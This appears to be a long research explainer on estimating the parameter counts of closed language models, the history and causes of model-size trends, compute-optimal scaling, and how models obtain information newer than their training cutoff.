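| Li's original paper | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 – 28.7 trillion |
| Outside check | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 – 8.3 trillion |
| Li's reply, across settings | 1.9 – 10.4 trillion | – |
| Li's revised paper | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 – 15.1 trillion |

The revised estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of about 1.1 to 11 trillion. That interval includes the 8 trillion rumoured for the related model Mythos 5.

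Li originally chose the scoring rule that gave the closest fit to the open models, but the revision shows that rules with similar fits can give very different estimates. With the floor in place, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from zero to two points keeps R² between 0.91 and 0.94, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters and the one for GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. GPT-4.1 therefore looks four times as large as Opus 4.7 with no penalty, but slightly smaller with a two-point penalty. Li chose to have no penalty because that leaves researchers fewer settings to adjust until they get the answer they want, which is a good reason but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

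The penalty affects the two models differently because Opus 4.7 often declines to answer when it is unsure, while GPT-4.1 almost always guesses. Without a penalty, guessing never lowers a score and sometimes raises it, while a model that knows an answer but declines to give it scores the same as one that doesn't know it.

Two Claude models show how large the effect can be. On tier five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the questions and its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%, which the revised formula converts to 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. It's very unlikely that Anthropic sold a model less than a twentieth the size of its predecessor as an upgrade, so Li treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower limits.

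The published numbers still don't all agree. An example on Pine AI's code page shows GPT-4.1 scoring 63.9% and gives its size as 400 billion parameters. Applying the formula further down the page to that score gives about 660 billion, and the revised paper gives 2.2 trillion. Anyone who quotes an estimate from this test should say which version it came from.

### What survived the check

The central finding held up under every scoring rule that Li and the two researchers tried. Larger open models recalled more of the obscure facts, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Li and the two researchers also agreed that recall at a given size had not improved over time, so one line can be used for both old and new models.

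Total parameters also remained a better predictor of recall than active parameters. Among MoE models, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in scores in the April version, and active parameters explained 51%. In the revision, the figures were 67% and 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those a given token doesn't use.

The advantage is smaller than those percentages suggest. Most of the MoE models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range limits how much variation the active count can explain. When Li used each count to predict the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for the total and 1.69 for the active count. Still, an estimate from recall is best read as an estimate of the total, and is a poor guide to how much computation each token takes.

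### Estimating size from ordinary benchmarks

Developers already publish scores on many standard tests, so it would be convenient to estimate size from those. Li fitted the same kind of line to four of them, using scores from the developers' own documents:

| Test | Open models | R² with size | R² of Li's test on the same models | Yearly gain at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.4 points |
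| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 7 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 10 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 24 points |

GPQA Diamond is the least useful benchmark for estimating size because it mostly tests reasoning, and developers keep finding ways to make models of the same size reason better. A model from 2026 can outscore one from 2024 that is several times as large. An estimate calibrated on older models would therefore overstate the size of a newer one.

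SimpleQA scores predict size much better, which fits the idea that recall depends on size, but ten models are too few to show how reliable the scores are as a predictor. Developers also tend to publish these scores only for their larger models, so the line is fitted to few small ones.

### Beyond the largest open model

Li's method is weakest for the models people most want to measure. In the revised calibration, the largest models are DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, with about 1 trillion each. An estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 depends on the fitted line holding at nearly three times the size of the largest model used to fit it.

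The line might bend. It is straight only because scores on some tiers are rising while scores on others have levelled off. By about 1.2 trillion parameters, models answer nearly everything in the first three tiers correctly, so further gains have to come from the harder tiers. If scores on tier six rise faster or more slowly than they did on the earlier tiers, the line's slope will change.

In the April version, the open models' scores on tier six hardly changed with size, and even V4-Pro got only 1.0%. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning mode on, got 43.2%. If it had scored 1.0% there too, its overall score would have been six points lower and its estimated size 3.8 trillion parameters instead of 9.7 trillion. More than half of the original estimate therefore came from questions on which open models of different sizes scored about the same.

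GPT-5.5 correctly answers factual questions that the open models get wrong, which is some evidence that it is larger than V4-Pro. But OpenAI might also have trained it on more of the pages that contain those answers. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The prediction interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the fitted line bends.

The largest models in the calibration aren't very good reference points either. The April estimate for Kimi K2.5 was three times too large, partly because Li had used the model's correct answers to define tier five. In the revision, the estimate for V4-Pro is about ten times too small when its reasoning mode is off. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same problem as Kimi, because tier six consists of questions it answered correctly. The revised paper's estimates for Gemini range from 4.1 to 34.5 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring,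 and Li advises against using them.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, could extend the calibration. The last recorded update to Pine AI's code came eleven days before Moonshot released K3's weights, and the calibration still stopped at 1.6 trillion. The revised line predicts a score for K3 of

0.159 × log₁₀(2,800) + 0.242 ≈ 79%.

If K3 scored near 79%, the 4.7 trillion estimate for GPT-5.5 would be more believable, but not confirmed, because individual models can easily score eight points above or below the line. A score of 75% would give an estimate of 1.6 trillion parameters for K3. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would add another data point near the top. K3.1 Pro and Ember-1 are further-trained versions of K3, so any difference between their scores and K3's would show how much post-training changes an estimate when the size stays the same.

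These tests would be cheap. Pine AI puts the cost of asking one model all 1,400 questions at $0.10 to $3. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* page also provides 170 models' answers to each question, so other researchers can try their own scoring rules on them.

### Completing famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on famous texts instead of obscure facts. Models were asked to supply the next word in passages from 37 well-known texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Every large model has probably seen these texts many times in training, so differences in what models remember should depend less on which data their developers chose.

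The passages were 4 to 24 words long. For each text and length, Nikolić tested 100 random places, worded the request in five ways, and counted an answer as correct if any of the five produced the right word. Nikolić used four obscure texts to measure how well each model could guess a word it hadn't memorised. Nikolić then combined each model's 444 accuracy figures into a single number, weighted to best separate the models, and fitted a curve relating that number to size.

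The method worked well for 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left each one out of the fit in turn, its estimated size was always within a factor of two of the true size. MoE models use only some of their weights at a time, so the curve usually underestimates their size. Nikolić therefore gives only a lower limit for them, which is the higher of two values: half the curve's estimate, or the size of the largest dense model that the MoE model clearly beats.

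The limits were correct for all 16 open MoE models in the test, but some were too low to be of much use. They ranged from 86% of the true size for WizardLM-2 to 11% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters but was given a limit of 111 billion.

For closed models, the limits include 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. These are compatible with a wide range of sizes. If Opus 4.6 has 5 trillion parameters, as Musk suggested for Opus, the limit is 9% of the true size, a slightly lower share than for any of the open models. That is only weak evidence against the 5 trillion figure, because the largest dense model available for comparison has 405 billion parameters.

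Nikolić also found the same limit of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and took this as a sign that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger. But the shared limit shows only that all three clearly beat a dense model with 111 billion parameters and did not clearly beat the next larger one. Models of quite different sizes could do that.

The two tests can even give opposite results on whether a model grew. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5, Li's original estimate fell from 158 to 65 billion parameters, while Nikolić's lower limit rose from 35 to 49 billion. Haiku 4.5 declines more of Li's questions, which probably explains the drop. Models have less reason to decline when Nikolić's test asks for the next word of *Hamlet*, but that test requires them to answer without reasoning first. Nikolić therefore couldn't include Gemini Pro or OpenAI's o-series, which don't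 let users turn reasoning off.

Both tests also assume that developers aren't hiding the model's size. A company could train a model to decline obscure questions or to avoid reciting famous books, perhaps for copyright reasons, and the model would look smaller than it is. Pine AI's code page lists notes on how easily someone could manipulate an estimate and on a second version of the test that would be harder to manipulate.

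### What output probabilities reveal

In 2024, researchers found a more exact way to work out one of a closed model's dimensions, its hidden width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, and the researchers calculated the width using some of these probabilities, which some services let customers see.

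The method relies on the output table, which turns a list of several thousand numbers into scores for perhaps a hundred thousand tokens. Each score is a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers, so the scores can't vary independently. A researcher can collect a set of scores for each of many different prompts and count the sets that are new, meaning that no combination of the earlier sets would produce them. Once this count reaches the hidden width, which is the length of the list, every further set is a combination of those already collected.

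This is a measurement and needs no calibration on other models. But it needs detailed probabilities, and Nikolić notes that most commercial providers don't offer full access to them.

Even an exact width isn't enough to work out a model's size, because the size also depends on how many layers and experts the model has. DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all have a hidden width of 7,168, but they have 671 billion, 1.6 trillion and 2.8 trillion parameters respectively.

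## How have model sizes changed since GPT-3, and why?

Language models grew much larger until GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The leading models then apparently shrank for about two years, and they have been growing again since 2025. Published sizes show most of the early growth, and also the recent growth among open-weight models. The evidence for the decline in between comes from a leak and from estimates.

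### Growth, decline and renewed growth

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million parameters. Two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is right, OpenAI's largest model then grew tenfold in two years and nine months, so growth slowed from nearly 40-fold a year to about 2.3-fold.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in April 2023 that the race to build larger models was ending. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared it to the earlier race for higher processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end. Erdil's 2024 estimates of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 11% and 22% of GPT-4's rumoured size, but both the estimates and the rumoured size are uncertain.

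Open-weight models provide indirect evidence. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outperformed the original GPT-4 and were the best open-weight models at the time on Artificial Analysis's index. A developer could therefore match GPT-4 with a far smaller model, whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic did so. But the largest open models kept growing throughout 2024, from Grok-1's 314 billion parameters in March to DeepSeek V3's 671 billion in December.

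That growth continued with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. 财新网's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 overtook V4-Pro as the largest open-weight model in July 2026. Closed models also appear to have grown, but the evidence is much weaker. For example, Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, but its interval starts at 1.5 trillion, below GPT-4's rumoured size.

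| Period | Published sizes | Leaks, remarks and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to early 2023: growth | GPT-1 117 million, GPT-3 175 billion, PaLM 540 billion | GPT-4 1.8 trillion |
| 2023 and 2024: smaller flagships | Llama 3.3 70 billion, Mistral Large 2 123 billion | GPT-4o 200 billion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 400 billion |
| 2025 and 2026: renewed growth | Kimi K2 1 trillion, V4-Pro 1.6 trillion, Kimi K3 2.8 trillion | Grok 4 3 trillion, GPT-5.5 4.7 trillion |

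### Dividing a training budget between size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended training very large models on relatively little data and ending training well before they stopped improving. Developers followed this advice for about two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2022 model with 530 billion parameters, was trained on only 270 billion.

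The advice changed when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training data. The fitted exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so doubling the parameters reduces the second term by 21% and doubling the data reduces the third by 18%.

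Since training takes about 6ND operations, a fixed budget C allows D = C/(6N) tokens. Making the model larger reduces the second term but leaves less data, which increases the third. The loss is lowest where a small change in N would alter both terms by the same amount. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

If the two exponents are equal, this simplifies to

D/N = (B/A)^(1/a).

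The best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every compute budget, so parameters and tokens should both grow with the square root of the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that if both exponents are 0.35, B has to be about 2.85 times A to give a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

The fitted exponents aren't quite equal, but Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two other ways, and all three methods gave nearly equal growth in model size and training text. With ten times the compute, they would train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text.

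Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and also used loss readings from partway through, when the rate was still high, to judge shorter runs. A shorter run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss by that point, so the readings made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how much data a model needs.

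To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and was much cheaper to run.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers have confirmed that parameters and data should grow roughly in proportion, but the best ratio is lower when the data are better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that sells access to its model also has to pay to run it.

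### Adding the cost of serving users

Running a model takes about 2N operations per token. If users send and receive S tokens over the model's lifetime, the total computation is

6ND + 2NS.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the values of N and D that minimise this sum for a fixed loss. A smaller model uses less compute for each token it processes for users, but it needs more training data to reach the same loss. Chinchilla's split is close to the best for a model with few users, but when there are many, the compute saved in serving a smaller model exceeds the extra compute needed to train it.

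In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects users to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same quality saves 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the total. The rest of the comparison follows from these figures:

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
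| Operations for training | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Operations for serving | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.3 × 10²² |

A developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use would do best to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%.

The calculation depends on small models continuing to improve when trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest, and found no point at which improvement stopped. Improvement did become slower than the Chinchilla formula predicts when the formula is fitted only to runs of ordinary length. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, so the result is less certain for frontier models.

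In an MoE model, N counts only active parameters, so heavy use is a reason to keep the active count low, but not the total. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 670 tokens per active parameter, 34 times Chinchilla's ratio of 20. Per total parameter, the figure is 21 for V4-Pro, close to Chinchilla's ratio, but 113 for V4-Flash. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, so there is no reason to expect the ratio to hold for either count.

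### Epoch AI's reasons for the decline

Erdil's 2024 article for Epoch AI gave four reasons why flagship models had become smaller. The first was that demand surged after ChatGPT, making serving costs more important. Meta's models fit this explanation well. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, raising tokens per parameter from 29 to 214. Erdil also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably trained GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to imitate larger models, a technique called distillation, but this remains a plausible guess.

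The second reason was that developers switched from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. This helps explain why they stopped building dense models like Megatron-Turing NLG, but it is a less convincing explanation for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla results a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4's leaked design and training compute imply that it was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, or 45 per active parameter. If that is right, OpenAI had already passed Chinchilla's ratio and didn't need to shrink the next model to reach it.

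Erdil's third reason was that reasoning makes small, fast models more attractive. A model that writes ten hidden tokens for every visible one is much more expensive to serve, and users have to wait for all of them. Open-weight releases support this only for active parameters. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with its highest reasoning effort as the default, although K3 has more total parameters than any earlier open model. Its 104 billion active parameters are about a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's.

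The fourth reason was synthetic data, text that models write for training other models. A developer can spend compute on producing better text instead of on training a larger model. Published weights don't show how much compute went into producing the training text, so they can't be used to test this explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of real text in the main stage of training, though mixing the two can make training faster.

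Erdil didn't expect the decline to last, partly because developers could switch to Chinchilla's rule only once. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the model sizes needed to check the first forecast, and the period for the second runs until about 2028.

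### Why models grew again

Sparser designs explain much of the growth in the size of open-weight models. A model's total parameter count can grow because each token uses more parameters, because each token uses a smaller share of the total, or both. The next table separates the two effects. In each row, multiplying the last two factors gives the change in the total.

| Change | Total | Factor from active count | Factor from lower active share |
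|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B to DeepSeek V3 | × 1.7 | × 0.09 | × 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4-Pro | × 2.4 | × 1.3 | × 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K2 | × 1.5 | × 0.86 | × 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | × 2.8 | × 3.3 | × 0.86 |

Until Kimi K2, the growth came entirely from using a smaller share of the weights. But from K2 to K3, the active parameter count more than tripled, and the active share rose slightly, from 3.2% to 3.7%. K3 therefore needs over three times as much arithmetic per token as K2, and sparsity can't explain why Moonshot accepted the increase.

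Moonshot AI made K3 larger than K2 partly because it believed size would help. *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布* (崔, 2026) quotes a company representative as arguing that more parameters raise the upper limit of a model's ability. Moonshot also reported that design and training changes made K3's scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, which would offset much of the extra cost.

Chips with more memory made large models easier to serve. Eight 80-gigabyte H100s hold 0.64 terabytes, too little even for V4-Pro at 4 bits per weight, while a GB200 rack holds 13.4 terabytes. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, has helped at least as much. PaLM's 540 billion weights take up 1.08 terabytes at 16 bits each. K3 has about five times as many weights, 2.8 trillion, but at 4 bits each they take up only 30% more memory, or 1.4 terabytes.

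Developers can train a model too large for one chip's memory by dividing it among many chips. In 2021, NVIDIA ran training steps this way for a dense model with a trillion parameters, using 3,072 A100 GPUs. Larger memory and faster connections mainly reduce the time lost to moving data between chips.

Training budgets have also grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

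Under Chinchilla's rule, a dense model should be 2.2 times as large when training compute increases fivefold. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be optimal with less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. At least one developer has probably passed that threshold since. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest training-compute estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. That much compute could train a dense model with about 2.7 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens, following Chinchilla's ratio.

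This calculation shows why a larger budget favours larger models, but it isn't an estimate of Astra's size. OpenAI may have used an MoE design and made the model smaller to reduce serving costs. The compute figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three confidence levels, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists their error margins as factors of 3, 10 and 31.

Compute budgets explain less about the sizes of the largest open-weight models. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B. By Chinchilla's rule, the best dense model for that much compute would have about 550 billion parameters, not far from Meta's choice. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro is much larger and took only a quarter of that compute. Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed how many tokens or GPU hours it used for K3's main training run. If it used as many tokens as V4-Pro's training did, the run took about 2.1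 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still less than Llama's.

### How fast are models growing?

The average yearly growth factor between two models is

(later size ÷ earlier size)^(1 ÷ years between them).

The result depends heavily on the choice of earlier model, even when the later one is always Kimi K3:

| Starting model | Date | Total parameters | Average growth per year to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | × 1.57 |
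| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | × 1.11 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | × 1.47 |
| GPT-4 (leak) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | × 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | × 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | × 2.8 |

Model size has grown 2.6-fold a year if the starting point is Llama 3.1 405B, but only 14% if it is GPT-4. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares a dense model with a sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so much of the increase is in weights that aren't used for any given token. The second compares two MoE models but relies on a leaked figure for GPT-4's size.

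The growth rate also depends on the end point. Three months before K3, the largest open model was V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. From GPT-4 to V4-Pro, size fell by about 4% a year.

Switch-C is the hardest model to fit into a single trend. Google researchers described it in January 2021, less than a year after GPT-3, yet it had as many parameters as V4-Pro. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) reports that it had 2,048 experts per layer and sent each token to just one of them. Switch-C had 143 times as many parameters as Google's dense T5-XXL but needed only a seventh of the arithmetic, and with the same computing budget it reached a given level of prediction error four times as fast.

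Fedus and colleagues also built Switch-XXL, which had only 395 billion parameters but used about seven times as much computation per token as Switch-C. After the same number of training steps, Switch-XXL predicted text better. It also scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a reading test, compared with 87.7 for Switch-C. Switch-C's extra experts therefore had not made up for its lower computation per token.

Switch-C and K3 differ in total parameters by less than a factor of two, but K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, more than a hundred times as many as Switch-C, which uses less than a billion. The trend in active parameters also differs from the trend in total parameters, since K3 uses fewer weights per token than GPT-3 did in 2020.

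### Omdia's figure of 5% a year

In spring 2026 the research firm Omdia reported that frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported the finding on April 27, almost three months before Moonshot announced K3. The press release, published as BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), doesn't list the models or explain how Omdia calculated their growth.

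The published sizes narrow down how Omdia could have arrived at its figure of 5% annual growth, which compounds to 28% over five years. Starting from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the largest model in 2026 would have only 223 billion. Starting from Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion, it would have 676 billion. Kimi K2 and V4-Pro were both larger than that. The figure makes sense only if Omdia's series already included a model with well over a trillion parameters in 2021. Switch-C fits, since 5% annual growth from its 1.6 trillion parameters leads to about 2 trillion in 2026. The increase from T5-XXL's 11 billion parameters in 2019 to Switch-C would also match the hundredfold increase before 2021, although the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would match it about as well.

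An earlier Omdia e-book supports this reading. In it, Harrowell, the analyst quoted in the press release, wrote that no developer had released a model larger than GPT-4 since 2023. A series with Switch-C near the beginning and GPT-4 as its maximum would be almost flat. It would also rely on the leak for GPT-4's size and leave out any growth in closed models of undisclosed size.

Stanford HAI found a similar result in data from February 2026 but interpreted it more cautiously. Reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate separately, had kept rising. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish model sizes, Stanford HAI concluded that the flat trend probably understates the real growth.

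Harrowell attributed the slowdown largely to agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Tools let a model get more done with ordinary processors instead of more expensive GPUs. But a slowdown that began in 2021 predates the wide use of such agents, and Moonshot built K3, its largest model, specifically for long agent tasks.

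## How do models get information newer than their training?

A larger model can recall more facts, but no model can recall an event that happened after its training data ended. Companies can supply newer information in three ways. They can train the model again on newer text, which is the only one of the three that changes the model's weights. They can let it search for web pages or posts when a user asks a question, which engineers call retrieval. Or they can connect it to a continuous feed, such as new posts on a platform or readings from a sensor, so that information arrives without a search.

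### Retraining and the cutoff date

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. The cutoff dates below come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* and, for Grok 4.7, xAI's developer documentation. The OpenAI and Google models are slightly older than those companies' current flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

| Model | Training cutoff | Age in early December 2026 | Can search |
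|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 5 months | Web |
| Grok 4.7 | May 2026 | 6 months | Web and X |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | 7 months | Web |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 in some fields) | 8 months (22 months) | Web |

A model's training cutoff depends on when the developer collected the training data, not on the model's size. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2 and as little as $0.10 for Haiku 5.5, so the two are probably very different in size, but they have the same cutoff.

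Models are already out of date when they are released because training, fine-tuning and safety testing take months, according to the *API glossary* from Brave, which sells search services to AI developers. Claude Fable 5 had a cutoff of January 2026 and was released on June 9, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, so it was more than four months behind at release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with a June cutoff, a gap of between two and three months.

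A new version doesn't always have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of August 2025 for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The latest models have a June 2026 cutoff, so the cutoff has moved forward twice, by about five months each time. Retraining at this pace keeps a model's knowledge of the world roughly current, but it can't supply yesterday's election result.

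Coverage can also be uneven before a model's stated cutoff date. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash has newer information in some fields, while in others its knowledge may stop in January 2025, like that of the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google doesn't explain the difference, but it probably added recent material to an older base model. Because coverage is uneven, some developers give two dates. The training data cutoff is the date of the newest material the model saw. The "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Brave describes as typically a bit earlier, is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most complete. The last few months before a cutoff are usually thinly covered because people keep writing about an event for years.

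Asking a model for its training cutoff is a poor way to learn it. *Grok 4*, a third-party copy of the instructions that xAI placed before that model's conversations, includes the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." Users who ask a model with that instruction will get the answer that it has no cutoff. But xAI tells developers that Grok has no information about current events beyond its training data unless they turn on its search tools. The instruction may loosely describe an app that can search, but it is wrong about the model's weights.

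### How a model looks something up

Suppose a user asks who won a football match last night. The model's input contains a short description of each tool it can use, including one for search, and the model has learned in training when such a tool is likely to help. To search, it writes a request in a fixed format instead of an answer. The request contains a query, such as the two teams' names and the date.

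When the model requests a search, the developer's software sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the model's input as text. The model doesn't visit any websites itself. It processes the results as tokens, as it would if the user had typed them. It may then request one of the pages, try a different query or write its answer, usually with links to the pages it used.

Searching doesn't change the model's weights. The retrieved passages influence the answer only while they are part of the input, so if another user asks the same question a minute later, the model has to search again. Access to live data therefore depends mostly on the product. A small model with a search tool can report last night's score, which even the largest model can't do without one. Anthropic notes that an administrator can disable web search for an organisation, which leaves its staff with the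 same Claude model but no news after June 2026. OpenAI likewise tells developers that a model's knowledge of current events depends on its cutoff, and that they have to supply anything newer themselves.

Size may still matter indirectly, because a more capable model may write better queries, be better at detecting contradictions between pages, and be better at deciding whether to search at all. That decision is hard when the model has an outdated answer stored from training. A question about last night's match clearly needs a search, but nothing in a question about who runs a government department indicates that the person named in the training data has since resigned. Brave calls the error of answering with the old name "silent staleness".

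### How Grok reads posts on X

Musk has presented data from X as a decisive asset for Grok, and the public documentation describes how Grok gets it. According to xAI's *X Search*, the model can call four functions:

- a keyword search, sorted by either "Top" or "Latest"
- a search by meaning, which can find posts that use different words from the query
- a search for users by name or description
- a function that fetches one post together with its parent posts and replies.

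The model decides which of these to call and how often, then reads the posts and answers with citations. This is ordinary retrieval, though posts are an unusual source for it. xAI's *Web Search* describes a separate tool that lets Grok search and browse web pages, which developers can restrict to up to five domains.

Developers pay for the posts separately, at $5 per thousand, plus $10 per thousand user profiles. In an example of a usage report from xAI, two searches returned 44 posts and three profiles, which would cost 25 cents. If the posts averaged 100 tokens each, Grok 4.7 would read them for less than one cent, at its price of $2 per million input tokens. Most of the bill is for access to the data, and very little is for the model's work. (A post that turns up in both searches counts twice.)

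In xAI's developer service, the settings affect what Grok can learn from a search. A developer can limit the search to 20 accounts and a range of dates, but these limits don't apply when Grok fetches a thread, so it can still read replies from other accounts. Grok also doesn't look at images or videos in posts unless the developer turns this on. With the default settings, if a caption said a video showed an explosion, Grok would read the caption but couldn't check it against the video. The Grok app may have different settings.

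With a continuous feed, software would watch for new posts and pass them to the model as they appeared, without waiting for a question. X suggests this use to outside developers too, under the name "real-time listening". Some program would still have to choose which posts the model sees, much as a search engine does, because there are too many to fit in its input. Suppose people write 500 million posts a day, with 50 tokens in each. Grok 4.7 accepts up to 500,000 tokens of input, enough for 10,000 posts, and that many would arrive in less than two seconds. Live cameras and microphones are also feeds, and they have other problems.

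Posts can also reach a model through training. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records that xAI disclosed nothing about how it acquires its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of Grok's training data comes from X.

### Errors in answers about the news

One of the largest international tests of AI assistants' news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about news and current affairs in 14 languages. Journalists then graded the answers. According to the German broadcaster DW, their criteria included accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated fact from opinion.

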